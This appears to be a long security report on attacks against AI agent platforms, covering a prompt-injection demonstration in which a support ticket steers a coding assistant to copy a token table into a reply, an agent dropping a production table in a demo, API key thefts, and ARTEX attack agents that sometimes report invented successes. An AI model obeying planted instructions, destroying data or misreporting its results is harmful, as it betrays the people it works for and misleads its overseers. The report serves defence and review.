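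Django's documentation says never to run a public site with the debug setting on. The operator could have found the mistake for free, since, as Secorvo points out, Django includes a command that checks for it before release.

The reviewers had no contract, so they also had to decide for themselves how far to go. They signed in with someone else's password, entered a panel that displayed private conversations, and used an employee's token to send a request to Microsoft. This was more intrusive than reading Moltbook's tables, which required no login. Signing in revealed the tokens, which the organisation might otherwise have overlooked. The request to Microsoft is harder to justify, because decoding the token had already shown what it permitted, and the organisation could have confirmed that the token still worked. IBM's testers did not face these choices, because they had permission and an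 isolated copy of the system.

### Why ordinary faults gave more than prompt injection

SRLabs says that prompt injection needs three things to do harm: access to private data, untrusted text that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. Even then, the attack works only if the model follows the planted text, and the attacker gets only what the assistant can reach in that session. Access through the administration panel had none of these limits. The panel showed every user's conversations at once, along with tokens for a service outside the application, without the model having to follow any planted text.

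SRLabs never tested the assistant's resistance to prompt injection, because it did not need to, so the case does not show that the model was secure. While the panel was open, an attacker could bypass the model, and money spent on protecting the model would have made no difference.

The firm now tests an agent's parts in the order it expects an attacker to reach them: exposed settings and panels, the identities and permissions the assistant holds, the application around the model, and finally the model itself. The case described by Rehme and colleagues ended at the second step.

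This order makes sense for a tester with limited time, since a debug page takes minutes to find and gives the same result every time. But a client may fix the easy faults and cancel the remaining tests. IBM's hidden issue text would have worked even against a perfectly configured assistant, because the assistant's job was to read issues. Injection can also be the only route for an attacker who cannot reach the server, as with an internal assistant that processes email from outside.

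An agent's permissions affect how much damage either kind of attack can do. In an invented but typical example from SRLabs, a support assistant needs to read the ticket a user has opened and search the public help pages, but its account can also read every ticket, read the internal wiki, manage users and obtain a token that works outside the application. Someone who steals the account's credentials gets all six abilities, and someone who hijacks the assistant through a ticket may get them too. Removing the four it doesn't need limits the damage in either case, without anyone having to predict how the attack will start.

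SRLabs also runs two tests that apply only to agents with tools and memory. It compares a tool's description with what the tool does, because a malicious tool can return correct results while sending data elsewhere. It also checks whether something written in one session can influence a later one. Because an outsider can do little of this, SRLabs starts with an ordinary user's access, then asks the client for the prompt structure and the list of tools, and finally for the architecture and the code. Each level of access reveals faults that the others miss.

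### How typical these systems are

Three systems are too few to show how common such faults are. Neither IBM nor SRLabs names the products, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out whether they use one of the products. Published cases are also a biased sample, because firms rarely write about tests that find nothing wrong. SRLabs calls its finding "One case, not a population" and says a study of how often such faults occur has yet to be done. The firm's list of publications, *Research*, did not include one by late October 2026.

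The largest set of figures comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that its testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% of all findings. The report draws on more than 16,500 tests, according to Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), written in partnership with Cobalt.

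These percentages are shares of findings, not of systems. An application whose only fault is serious would have a high-risk share of 100%, while one with the same fault and nine trivial ones would have 10%. The figures also cover all applications that use a language model, including chatbots that cannot act on other services. They suggest that serious faults make up a larger share of what testers find in AI products, but they do not show what proportion of agent platforms a stranger could take over.

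It is also uncertain whether company-built agents have improved since 2025. The IBM team approached that question by analysing OpenClaw in 2026, reasoning that companies often take ideas or code from influential open-source agents. The analysis is a reasonable guide to the designs that developers are copying, and OpenClaw has more layers of defence than the two products had. But a company that adapts the code may change or drop those layers, so a direct answer would require retesting the two products.

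## The Supabase connector that let a support ticket reach private tables

IBM's testers hid instructions in a GitHub issue for an agent to read. In mid-2025, General Analysis, an AI security company, used a similar method to reach a database, hiding instructions in a customer's support ticket. The agent in this test ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and accessed the database through Supabase's MCP server. The attack did not require an exposed table or a leaked key.

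### From the ticket to the reply

The demonstration is set in a company that runs its customer support on Supabase. One table holds the messages on each ticket, and another, "integration_tokens", holds credentials for outside services. Customers can write messages and read the replies but can't see the token table. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main steps of the attack, which go roughly as follows.

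1. A customer files a ticket whose text addresses Cursor's assistant instead of the support staff. It tells the assistant to read the token table and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The assistant fetches the tickets through the MCP server. The model receives the developer's request and the customer's text together, and may take both as instructions.
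4. The assistant queries the token table. It works under the service role, which skips the row-level rules, so Postgres returns the tokens.
5. The assistant inserts a new message containing the tokens into the customer's ticket.
6. The customer opens the ticket and reads the reply.

The customer could then use the tokens with the companies that issued them. The developer had asked for a list of tickets, a routine request in a support system.

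### Why a test of the access rules would pass

Somebody had permission to take each step. Customers may write on their own tickets and read the replies. A developer may read every table in her own project. By design, the service role may read and write everything. A reviewer who tried to read, insert, update and delete rows in every table as a visitor, as a customer and with the service key would get the expected result each time and could fairly report that the rules worked.

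Such a test checks each role separately. In this attack, the person with the fewest rights wrote text that steered the program with the most, and that text reached the program only through the model's input. The database received an ordinary query from a role allowed to run it.

General Analysis stressed that the service role bypasses RLS. Supabase's reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), lists the claim that the connector bypasses RLS as untrue. It says the rules "remain fully enforced", though the server may run with higher privilege, as it did here. Both statements are accurate, because Postgres did apply its rules and one of them exempts the service role. But Supabase's wording could easily reassure a developer who has written careful policies and doesn't realise that they don't apply to the role her assistant uses.

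### Three conditions as a review method

Willison calls the case a "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. SRLabs also considers all three necessary for a harmful injection. Reviewers can look for these conditions on paper, before any attack, because each is a property of the set-up.

For the first condition, the reviewer lists what the agent's credentials can read, which is often far more than its task needs. The second list covers every place where a stranger can write something the agent may later read, including tickets, display names, product reviews and server logs. The third covers every way the agent can send data out, including replies, emails, web requests and changes to a public code repository. If all three lists have entries, the reviewer should assume that a stranger can get the data, and change the agent's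 setup so that one list is empty.

Unlike trying out attacks, this method gives a result that doesn't depend on the model. An assistant that ignores fifty planted instructions may follow the next one, so a run of failed attacks is weak evidence that it is safe. However, the method also flags many useful agents as unsafe, including some whose model would refuse nearly every planted instruction. It identifies designs that could leak data but doesn't estimate how often they would.

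According to Willison, most attacks of this type require the user to have installed several connectors, including one that reads private data and another that can send it somewhere. Supabase's connector, like GitHub's before it, can meet all three conditions alone. A reviewer has to look at everything the agent can use, because two connectors that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

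Supabase credits Willison with raising the issue but restates his conditions "in technical terms" as a language model that interprets instructions, autonomous use of tools, and access to private data. This version is much less useful because it omits exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send data out, the two conditions an operator can most easily change. Almost any useful agent meets Supabase's conditions, including one that reads only its owner's files and can't send anything anywhere.

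The table applies Willison's version to the demonstration and to four variations on it.

| Set-up | Private data | Strangers' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | All tables, including tokens | Tickets | A reply in the ticket |
| Read-only access | Private tables | Tickets | None through the database |
| Read-only access, and the assistant can open web pages | Private tables | Tickets | Web requests |
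| Write access to the support tables only | Other customers' messages | Tickets | A reply in the ticket |
| Write access to a development copy with invented data | None | None | A reply in the ticket |

In the fourth set-up, the agent has its own database role, with grants on only the support tables. A query for the tokens fails at the first of Postgres's two checks, whatever instructions the ticket contains. The attacker could still get the assistant to copy other customers' messages into her own ticket. Preventing that requires limiting the agent to one customer's rows at a time, which is close to the IBM team's recommendation that permissions depend on the task as well as the user.

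Other companies put the limit outside the database. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* proposes a gateway between the model and the database that checks each action against a policy and could refuse any query on the token table. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a similar, working defence and replays the attack to show that the software blocks it. Both pages promote tools for this purpose. A database grant protects a table just as well without an extra program, but a gateway can also cover tools that aren't databases and keep a record.

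### What read-only access removes and what it leaves

Willison notes that setting Supabase's server to read-only blocks the database write that delivered the tokens to the attacker. According to Supabase, the server then runs SQL as a read-only Postgres user and disables its other tools that make changes, such as those that alter the database structure or deploy server code. In the demonstration, the insert at step 5 would fail, and the customer would find no tokens in her ticket.

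Steps 1 to 4 would still work. The assistant could read the token table and print it in the developer's conversation, and the contents might then reach the model provider's records and any logs the editor keeps. Supabase says prompt injection remains "the number one concern" in this mode. Willison credits the company with recommending read-only access but still describes the risk of connecting such an assistant to a real database as enormous.

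Read-only access keeps an agent from leaking data by writing it to the database, but it doesn't block other routes. Coding assistants can usually run commands and fetch web pages, and an attacker could plant instructions that use either to send data out. A reviewer should also check which Postgres functions the read-only user may call, since some extensions let a query send a web request.

How a server enforces the restriction matters too. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines a different connector, Anthropic's reference server for Postgres databases. That server ran the agent's query inside a read-only transaction and then rolled everything back. But it accepted several statements in one request, so the first could close the transaction and the next could delete every table. Anthropic had deprecated the server in July 2025, but people were still downloading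 the package about 21,000 times a week.

Datadog recommends a database user with restricted privileges, because such a user can't write even after the transaction has ended. Supabase's read-only mode works that way, which makes it the sounder of the two designs. Datadog found one gap in the Anthropic server that restricted privileges did not close. Successive requests shared the same database connections, so an attacker could change a setting, such as the query time limit, and make other users' queries fail.

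### Supabase's warnings, approvals and advice on production data

Supabase first tried to make the model less likely to follow commands found in the data. Its server now wraps query results in a warning against doing so. The company tested the warning by trying the attack on less capable models, which are more vulnerable to it, and experimented with a second model that looks for dangerous content. In its September post, Supabase concluded that these measures had reduced the risk without eliminating it, but it gave no success rates from the tests. The company tells users of the connector that the wrapping is "not foolproof".

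The developer is the next defence, since Cursor and most similar programs ask for approval before each tool call. In the demonstration, she would have seen a request to read the token table and then one to insert a message, though she only wanted a list. An alert developer would probably refuse. But Supabase expects developers to tire of checking requests, and it warns about automatic approval and text that sits off screen.

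Approval also depends on the editor showing the query before running it. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review* confirms that an update had accidentally removed the SQL from the approval prompt, so users saw it only after it had run. The suggested workaround was to have the agent write the exact SQL in the chat first. This can catch mistakes but is weak protection against an attack, because an agent following a planted instruction may write one query in the chat and run another.

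For people who run the model themselves, Supabase recommends a design called CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. The first plans the steps and calls the tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a second model that can't call any tools. With the support tickets, the first model would decide to fetch and display them, and the customer's instruction would reach only the second, which couldn't act on it. A developer using an off-the-shelf editor can't split the work this way.

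Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live database that customers use. This is good advice because the invented tokens in a test database are useless if stolen. But Supabase acknowledges in the same post that vibe coders develop directly on the live database, without a separate test copy. They are the people most likely to use the connector and least likely to have anyone check their setup.

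### Default permissions in 2026

When General Analysis published its findings, developers ran the MCP server on their own machines and signed in with a token they had created by hand. Supabase (2025) introduced a hosted version on October 3, with sign-in through the browser. Permissions were all or nothing, so developers had to grant the assistant access to server functions even if they didn't want it to use them.

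As of July 2026, Supabase recommends both read-only mode and project scoping, which confines the server to a single project. Each setting is off unless the connection address includes it. The addresses that Supabase generates in its dashboard and documentation include both settings, but the example address at the top of the server's GitHub page includes neither. An assistant connected through that example address has write access and can reach every project in the organization the developer chose at sign-in.

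Of the three restrictions Supabase had introduced by then, only read-only mode would have stopped the ticket attack. Project scoping wouldn't have, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. Switching off groups of tools wouldn't have helped much either, because the tool that fetches the tickets runs any SQL it receives. Removing it to protect the tokens would also have cut off the assistant's access to the tickets.

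Several later changes affect whose permissions the agent uses. Supabase (2026) began testing narrower access tokens on August 10 but said they didn't yet work with the MCP server, so users who needed a token for it had to create one with full account access, a type Supabase advised against in the same notice. Supabase added support for the server with the general release in October. A narrower token helps against this attack only if it denies writes, because every step can be done with permission to read and write one project's database.

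On August 24, Supabase (2026) began letting companies manage the connection from Claude centrally. Until then, only an organization's owners could authorize it. Now each employee's agent runs with that employee's role, so a read-only member's agent can't write. But if a developer can read and write everything, so can her agent. The feature requires business plans from both Supabase and Anthropic, as well as the identity service Okta, so it doesn't help the solo builder described in Supabase's post.

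Version 0.8.0 of the server, which NewReleases' *mcp-server-supabase* (2026) dates to April 30, adds an advisory about RLS that appears when an agent lists the tables. This could well prevent the faults that the mass scans found, but it has little bearing on the ticket attack, in which RLS was on and the agent bypassed it.

The agent could instead have the same rights as the person it is helping. Supabase publishes a second MCP server that connects an application's own users through the Data API. If a support worker's assistant used that worker's sign-in, RLS would apply to its queries, and the assistant couldn't read the token table unless the worker could.

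### A demonstration and not an observed theft

General Analysis attacked a test system that it had set up itself. The test proves that the path exists, and Supabase acknowledges this by describing a nearly identical attack in its own documentation. The test doesn't show that anyone has lost data this way. Supabase stated in September 2025 that no customer leaks through MCP had been reported.

That statement is weaker than it may sound, because the company can count only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and this attack's queries look like a developer's normal work. An owner can check for the attack by searching the messages table for text that looks like a key. The stolen data leaves the database as a message in a ticket, which should still be there unless the attacker also had the assistant delete it. Logs of the connector's queries, which Supabase recommends keeping, would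 also show reads of the token table that no developer asked for.

### The agent that dropped a production table

A later case sounds like the real incident that was missing. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026). According to its headline, the agent dropped a production table, deleting it and all its data. In the article, a developer asks Cursor to implement the fix for a ticket in Linear, a service for tracking software tasks. Cursor loads a skill with instructions for handling tickets, and a few tool calls later a table of insurance claims is gone.

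Migdal writes, "We ran this as a controlled demo", and nothing in the article suggests that the table held anyone's real claims. The security company Eve Security published the article first, and the article's recommendations describe a type of product that sits between agents and the services they use. Migdal doesn't say which model Cursor was running, how many attempts the demo took or whether the approval prompts were on. If they were on, the developer would have had a chance to refuse the deletion.

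The instruction was in a skill file the team had installed, whereas the one in the Supabase demonstration was in a support ticket that any customer could file. An attacker would have to publish a malicious skill and get the team to adopt it, or alter one already in use, which is harder than filing a ticket. Migdal's advice to vet skills and connectors as carefully as any other outside software is sensible for that reason.

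Willison's conditions don't catch this case because no data had to leave. An agent that can't send anything out would pass his test and could still delete the table. A reviewer who cares about damage as well as theft also needs to check whether untrusted text can reach an agent that can change or destroy something valuable. Read-only access fully prevents this damage if the server enforces it properly, but it only partly prevents theft. A company with a recent backup can restore a deleted table, but it can't take back a token that a stranger has copied.

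Migdal argues that existing controls check whether a credential is valid but not whether the action makes sense, and he recommends software that judges an agent's intent. A simpler rule, that no agent may delete a live table without a person's consent, would have been enough here. Supabase has adopted something like it for its command-line tool, which coding agents also use. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* reports that version 3, released on November 2, 2026, works on a local copy by default and asks before changing a hosted project, with "No" as the default answer. When nobody is there to answer, the command fails unless it includes an explicit flag, though an agent that writes its own commands could presumably add the flag. The change does not cover the MCP server, which still relies on the editor to ask.

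## Thefts of the API keys that agent tools hold

General Analysis stole fake tokens from a test system it had built, but in 2026 attackers took working keys from organisations that make, test or run agents. Most of the keys were for accounts with model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge for each request, so a thief can use the models and the owner is usually billed. The blog rud.is (2026), whose writer plants decoy credentials to see who takes them, suggests that thieves may also sell the keys or test what else they give access to.

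### Comet's Opik and the saved provider keys

Comet makes Opik, an open-source platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. A company might use it to have one model grade the answers that another gives to customers. The grading model also needs an API key, which the company can save in Opik's settings.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises Comet's disclosure of a theft between October 24 and 26, 2026. The intruder started with an API key from an unused comet.com account. Comet says it has no evidence that the key leaked from its own systems. The account had no administrator rights and could not reach customers' workspaces, but it could reach a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. There, the intruder used a flaw in the provider settings to obtain 29 of Comet's own OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

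Comet has not described the flaw exactly, but its fix suggests what happened. Opik masks saved keys so users cannot read them in the settings, but it sends the key with every request to the provider's address. If a user could change that address and keep the saved key, the next request would send the key to whoever runs the new address. Comet now makes users re-enter the key whenever they change the address. Brinsa found that the matching change to the open-source code rejects updates that change the address but keep the saved key, which makes this explanation very likely.

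Other products have had a similar gap. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73264* describes one in Prowler, a cloud security platform, which would send a provider key to an unchecked address. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* covers LiteLLM, a model gateway that passes requests from many applications to several model providers and holds the keys for each. It reports that the company's decoys recorded more than 2,000 attempts to get a key out of LiteLLM this way from April to June 2026.

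Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-7959* disputes the high severity rating of a related entry about a changeable address in its own chat interface for models. It argues that only an administrator can set the address, and administrators already control the whole system. This defence is fair if the people who can edit the address are also trusted with the keys. Comet says the attack needs an account with permission to edit provider settings, but doesn't say whether the idle account had that permission or whether the intruder used other accounts created during the attack.

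The incident did not involve people who run Opik on their own servers, although earlier releases contained the flaw. A standard self-hosted installation also has no login and treats anyone who can reach it as an authorised user. Upgrading adds the rule about re-entering keys, but the new limit on which addresses Opik may contact stays relaxed until the owner tightens it.

A credential review should have found the idle account and flagged the large number of provider keys in test workspaces. It would probably have missed the flaw in the settings, since a list of keys and permissions doesn't show what happens when someone edits an address. Finding that flaw requires testing with an ordinary account. Comet learned of the theft from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity, and has since added its own alerts for changes to provider settings and for unusual outgoing traffic.

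### METR's key on a personal server

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had an API key stolen in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server and had deliberately put a dashboard online behind a Google sign-in. The researcher had vibe coded the dashboard, and its login check failed open, so it let everyone in when it stopped working. The server was open to the internet for several days.

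METR suspects the attacker found the site by searching public records of new websites for names that suggested agents or language models. The attacker then asked an agent for its model API key and got it, much as Cruz had got one from his own OpenClaw agent. The attacker also added a sign-in key for the server, so fixing the dashboard alone would not have ended the intrusion.

Over three weeks, the thief used model credits worth about $600,000, which the model company had given METR for free. This made the theft harder to notice, because METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on a key with free credits. The heavy use and odd error messages did not stand out, because METR's evaluations normally produce both. The internal usage dashboard also did not show all users when the provider was refusing requests for exceeding its limits.

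METR had deliberately made keys for public models easier to use than keys for unreleased ones. This limited the damage, since the stolen key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. But METR's rules were not clear enough about copying its keys to machines it did not manage. It has since clarified them, added spending alerts where providers allow them, and required a security review before researchers put applications online.

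### Tools that store keys for their customers

The keys stolen from Comet and METR were their own, but OpenCode Console, a service from the makers of a widely used coding agent, stores customers' provider keys so that a team can share access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that on October 16 an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The incident affected 1.4% of Console users. OpenCode linked it to distillation, training one model on another's answers, which requires a very large number of requests.

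Some of those users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred dollars, and others of more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode has not disclosed how the intruder got in. Braintrust, another evaluation platform, also had to tell customers to replace their stored provider keys. SecurityWeek reports that at least one customer was affected and three others had suspicious jumps in usage.

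Even if a customer reviews its own account perfectly, an API key it gives to an agent tool service can be stolen, because the weak point may be a server the customer has never heard of. The customer can still limit what a thief could do with the key.

### What Amazon's decoys recorded

Amazon runs a network of decoys called MadPot, which Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes as tens of thousands of fake servers that imitate the software attackers target most. CJ Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, some of these servers captured requests from AI agents running on ARTEX, an open-source program for automated penetration tests. The requests contained the agents' own records of criminal campaigns.

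According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, these decoys posed as services for accessing language models. An agent sends its instructions and history to the model with each request, so the ARTEX agents sent Amazon their operators' orders and their own notes. The attackers had presumably mistaken the decoys for exposed servers that offered free model access.

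The notes describe agents that searched the internet for AI applications, took their model keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used those keys to make the model requests for further thefts. The hundreds of named targets include LiteLLM gateways and servers running Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Operators told the agents to prefer companies' live sites over personal projects and to grade each key by what it gave access to. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) lists the ways in, including default administrator passwords, half-finished installations and exposed configuration files. An ordinary review before launch would find all of these.

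The notes are much better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what they got. Amazon could not confirm every outcome in them and says a target's appearance there doesn't prove a breach. The agents may also have misreported their results. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found that ARTEX agents sometimes invent successes. The thefts may have begun before October 3. Cybernews gives that date as the start of the campaign, but Moses gives it as the start of the period in which the decoys captured the requests.

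Amazon published wider figures from MadPot in December. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in common AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. These are attempts on decoys, which have no customers or real data, so they can't be converted into a count of victims. One operator with a few automated agents can make thousands of attempts, and an attempt that works on a decoy built to look vulnerable might fail on a patched server.

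Decoys better measure how quickly attackers act. Half of the new decoys that imitated AI systems received their first attempted exploit within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024. The dashboard on the METR researcher's server stayed open for days. A fault left to be fixed after launch may therefore let an attacker steal a key on the first day.

One decoy imitated an MCP server with a tool that handed out fake cloud credentials. Clubic reports that an agent picked that tool in 348 milliseconds, tried the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. Amazon is only moderately confident that no person was directing the agent. Using a different decoy, rud.is recorded a machine taking a planted credential and trying it on one of Amazon's cheapest models ten seconds later.

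Public reports of confirmed break-ins at real gateways are harder to find. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one from July, in which intruders connected a server running LiteLLM to a cryptocurrency mining pool. A security specialist quoted in the article said the attack followed the same pattern as cloud break-ins since 2018, except that this server also held credentials and access to models in one place.

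### How many agent tools rely on fixed keys

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a new kind of credential, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that suggests how many keys there are to steal. The analysis found that 88% of the servers need credentials. Static API keys or personal access tokens, which usually work until somebody cancels them, are used by 53%, while 8.5% use OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password, usually through tokens that expire.

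These figures are shares of published programs, so a connector that nobody has installed counts as much as one with thousands of users. They also leave out connectors that companies run as closed services, such as Supabase's hosted connector. They are a fairly good guide to what an open-source developer is likely to write, but a weaker one to how most people connect their agents.

A 2026 survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, but only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. The rest may have included cancelled keys and invented examples. Counts based on patterns alone, such as the 572 apparent API keys in Moltbook's public posts, may therefore include many that don't work. Still, any visitor to GitHub could copy the 2,117 valid secrets, and the survey could not cover files in private repositories or on laptops.

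Switching to OAuth would remove many permanent keys but would not stop theft. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) reports that attackers got into the cloud platform Vercel through an OAuth connection. An employee had linked a Google account to the AI platform Context.ai, which the attackers had breached. OAuth tokens are normally bearer credentials too, so a thief can use one until it expires or the owner revokes it.

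### A credential review of one key

Suppose a hotel company uses a testing tool to grade its booking assistant's replies. The tool holds one model provider API key, which a contractor created 14 months ago. Reviewing this key takes six steps.

**Inventory.** The reviewer lists every copy of the key and everyone who can use it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each credential's owner, permissions and expiry date, and how to replace it. The hotel's key is in the tool's settings, in a file on a server and on the contractor's laptop. The copy on the laptop is the hardest to find. Similarly, a search of METR's own machines would have missed the key on its researcher's rented server. The record can also be wrong about what a system holds. In May, after an outside researcher reported a bug in a METR database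 meant only for results from public models, METR discovered that the database also contained sensitive results, which the bug could have exposed.

The key can call every model in the company's account and spend without limit, but the grader needs only one cheap model and perhaps $40 a month. The reviewer moves the key to its own project with a spending cap, if the provider offers one, and restricts it to requests from the tool's address. A token stolen from a customer of the internet company Cloudflare had no such restrictions. Columbus Post reports that the token covered a whole account and that the attackers made about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

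The key has no expiry date and is tied to the account of a contractor who left in the spring. The reviewer ties the new key to the tool instead and sets it to expire in three months. Expiry protects well against old copies of a key, and regular checks for unused accounts might have closed the one the intruder used at Comet. Expiry does little against a thief who tries a key ten seconds after taking it, and even the three weeks that METR's thief needed would fall within the new key's three-month life.

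An agent tool may show a stored API key only as a row of dots, yet a user who can change the provider's address could have the key sent to their own server. To test for this, the reviewer replaces the key with a worthless test key, signs in as an ordinary user and tries to change the address. The tool should refuse, or at least ask for the key again. Copies of keys in plain files are easier to steal. Ganesan describes how malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for them.

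The reviewer rehearses revoking a stolen key. After the OpenCode breach, the security firm Safeguard advised creating a new key, updating every system that uses the old one, cancelling the old one and then checking that the provider rejects it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The rehearsal shows that the booking assistant shares this key, so cancelling it would stop the hotel's bookings, and each system needs its own key.

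If the grader and the assistant use separate keys, the company can tell their requests apart. OpenAI lets customers track usage by key for this purpose. The reviewer then sets an alert at twice the grader's normal use and names a person responsible for answering it. At METR, the extra requests were visible for three weeks, but they looked like research.

### Vaults that keep keys out of the model's text

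The healthcare company in Maiti's study was moving its agents' keys into a vault, a separate program that adds them to outgoing requests. Kenney and colleagues tested a version of this design made by their own employer, Corvic AI. In that version, the agent's code names a stored connection, such as GitHub, and sends its request without a key. A trusted component outside the agent attaches the right key, but only if the request is going to the address saved for that connection.

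On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments with 16 checks, and every check gave the result they had specified in advance. A request to GitHub worked although the agent's code held no credential. The code found no key in its environment variables, its own copy of the request or the usual places on disk. Requests to three services that return whatever they receive came back without a key.

This is reasonable evidence that the vault does its basic job, but it comes from the vault's maker and covers few kinds of attack. Nobody tried to steal a key by manipulating a model, and the search relied partly on recognisable key formats, so it could have missed an unusual one. One connection failed because the vault sent the key in a form the service did not accept. That caused no leak, but a developer in a hurry might get around such a failure by pasting the key into the agent's settings.

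Comet's Opik already hid saved keys from users and attached them to outgoing requests, much like a vault. The theft there probably succeeded because somebody could change the destination. Kenney and colleagues showed that their vault sends a key only to the saved address, but they did not show whether a user can edit that address and keep the key, which is the most important missing check. They also did not test what happens when the approved service redirects a request elsewhere.

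A vault would have stopped the METR agent from printing its key. The attacker could still have sent requests through the vault from the server, but would have lost access as soon as METR shut that server down. Vaults do little about excessive permissions. In the team's judgement, adding the vault reduced the risk from over-privileged connections only from 20 to 15 out of 25, while the risk of a key going to the wrong address fell from 20 to 4. A vault is also a more valuable target than a single agent. The ARTEX operators targeted LiteLLM gateways, which do a similar job for model keys.

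### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

Ganesan's proposal would replace the bearer credential. It borrows from passkeys, which let people sign in to websites without a password. The person's device keeps a private key in a protected chip and never sends it. The website sends a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the site checks the signature against a public key it already has. A copied signature can't be reused because the next challenge will be different.

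An agent cannot use a passkey directly, because each use needs a human gesture such as a fingerprint. In Ganesan's design, a separate program on the machine controls the protected keys and signs for the agent. A person first approves a mandate, a signed statement of which services the agent may use, for which actions and until when. The software that launched the agent, rather than the model, identifies the service being connected to for the signing program, so text planted in a web page cannot make the agent sign in to a service that has no key on the machine. For risky actions, such as publishing a software package, the person must approve that one action on a phone or another device. Comet reported that an attacker who had taken over a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials released two malicious versions of the package, which a stolen token alone would not have allowed under this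 rule.

Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so there are no results to check these claims against. He argues informally that the design would have limited five earlier incidents. His analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine. The table compares how ordinary storage and both designs handle the attacks in this section. Its entries for hardware keys are based only on the design.

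| What the attacker does | Key in the agent's settings | Key in a vault | Key in protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent for its key, as at METR | May get the key | Agent has no key to give | Agent has no key to give |
| Changes the provider's address, probably as at Comet | May get the key | May get the key if the vault allows the change | Gets at most a signature that other services reject |
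| Takes over the machine that holds the key | Gets the key | May get every key in the vault | Cannot copy the key, but may be able to use it there |
| Plants instructions to misuse a permitted service | May succeed | May succeed | May succeed within the mandate |

Services would also have to accept such signatures. For services that don't, Ganesan lets the signing program obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model, as a vault does. Only 8.5% of the open-source MCP servers use OAuth, so most connectors would need several changes to support hardware keys. The hotel company could give its grader a separate key with a spending cap today.

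## AI systems as reviewers of the Supabase platform

Most of the Supabase faults described so far came from how customers had set up their projects, but a customer who sets everything up correctly can still lose data if Supabase's own software has a fault. In October 2025, the security start-up Hacktron found a way to get from one customer's database into others, using its own AI tool for much of the search. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found further faults by reading Supabase's public source code.

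### Where one customer's database ends

Supabase runs databases for many customers on machines it manages. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, an online guide, explains that customers of such services get a role inside the database but no account on the underlying machine. Tenant isolation therefore depends on that machine and the network around it, not on database permissions. Row-level rules separate the users of one application, but they don't stop an intruder who controls the machine from reading every table on it, along with any keys stored there in plain text.

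Postgres has a superuser role that skips permission checks and can read files and start programs on the machine. Hosting providers try to keep customers from obtaining it. Supabase gives its customers a role named "postgres" but keeps the superuser role for itself. This restriction is hard to enforce. The PostgreSQL Europe conference talk *Nobody Gets to Be Superuser (Until I Broke In)* claims that its speaker obtained superuser access at nearly every company that hosts Postgres, with a different bug each time.

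### The four failures behind SupaPwn

*SupaPwn*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and colleagues, describes an attack chain that led from an ordinary customer account to control of other databases in the same region. Four boundaries had to fail for the attack to work.

The database's permissions failed first. Supabase uses an extension called Supautils, which lets customers do some things that Postgres normally reserves for the superuser. A flaw involving Supautils and an extension that connects one Postgres database to another let a customer become a full superuser. Hacktron's *Securing Internet-Critical Software* lists this step as an "event-trigger privilege window", which suggests that the customer's code briefly ran with elevated rights.

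As a database superuser, Hacktron could now run commands on the machine hosting the database. These commands ran under an account with few rights, but the machine also had a badly configured program that ran with its owner's rights no matter who started it. Hacktron used this program to become root, the account that controls everything on a Linux machine.

Up to this point, an intruder might have controlled little more than the machine that held their own database. But that machine also stored credentials for the system that manages Supabase's databases, which gave access to other customers' databases across the region. One machine presumably didn't need such broad access, and narrower credentials would probably have contained the intrusion, just as they limit what a hijacked agent can do.

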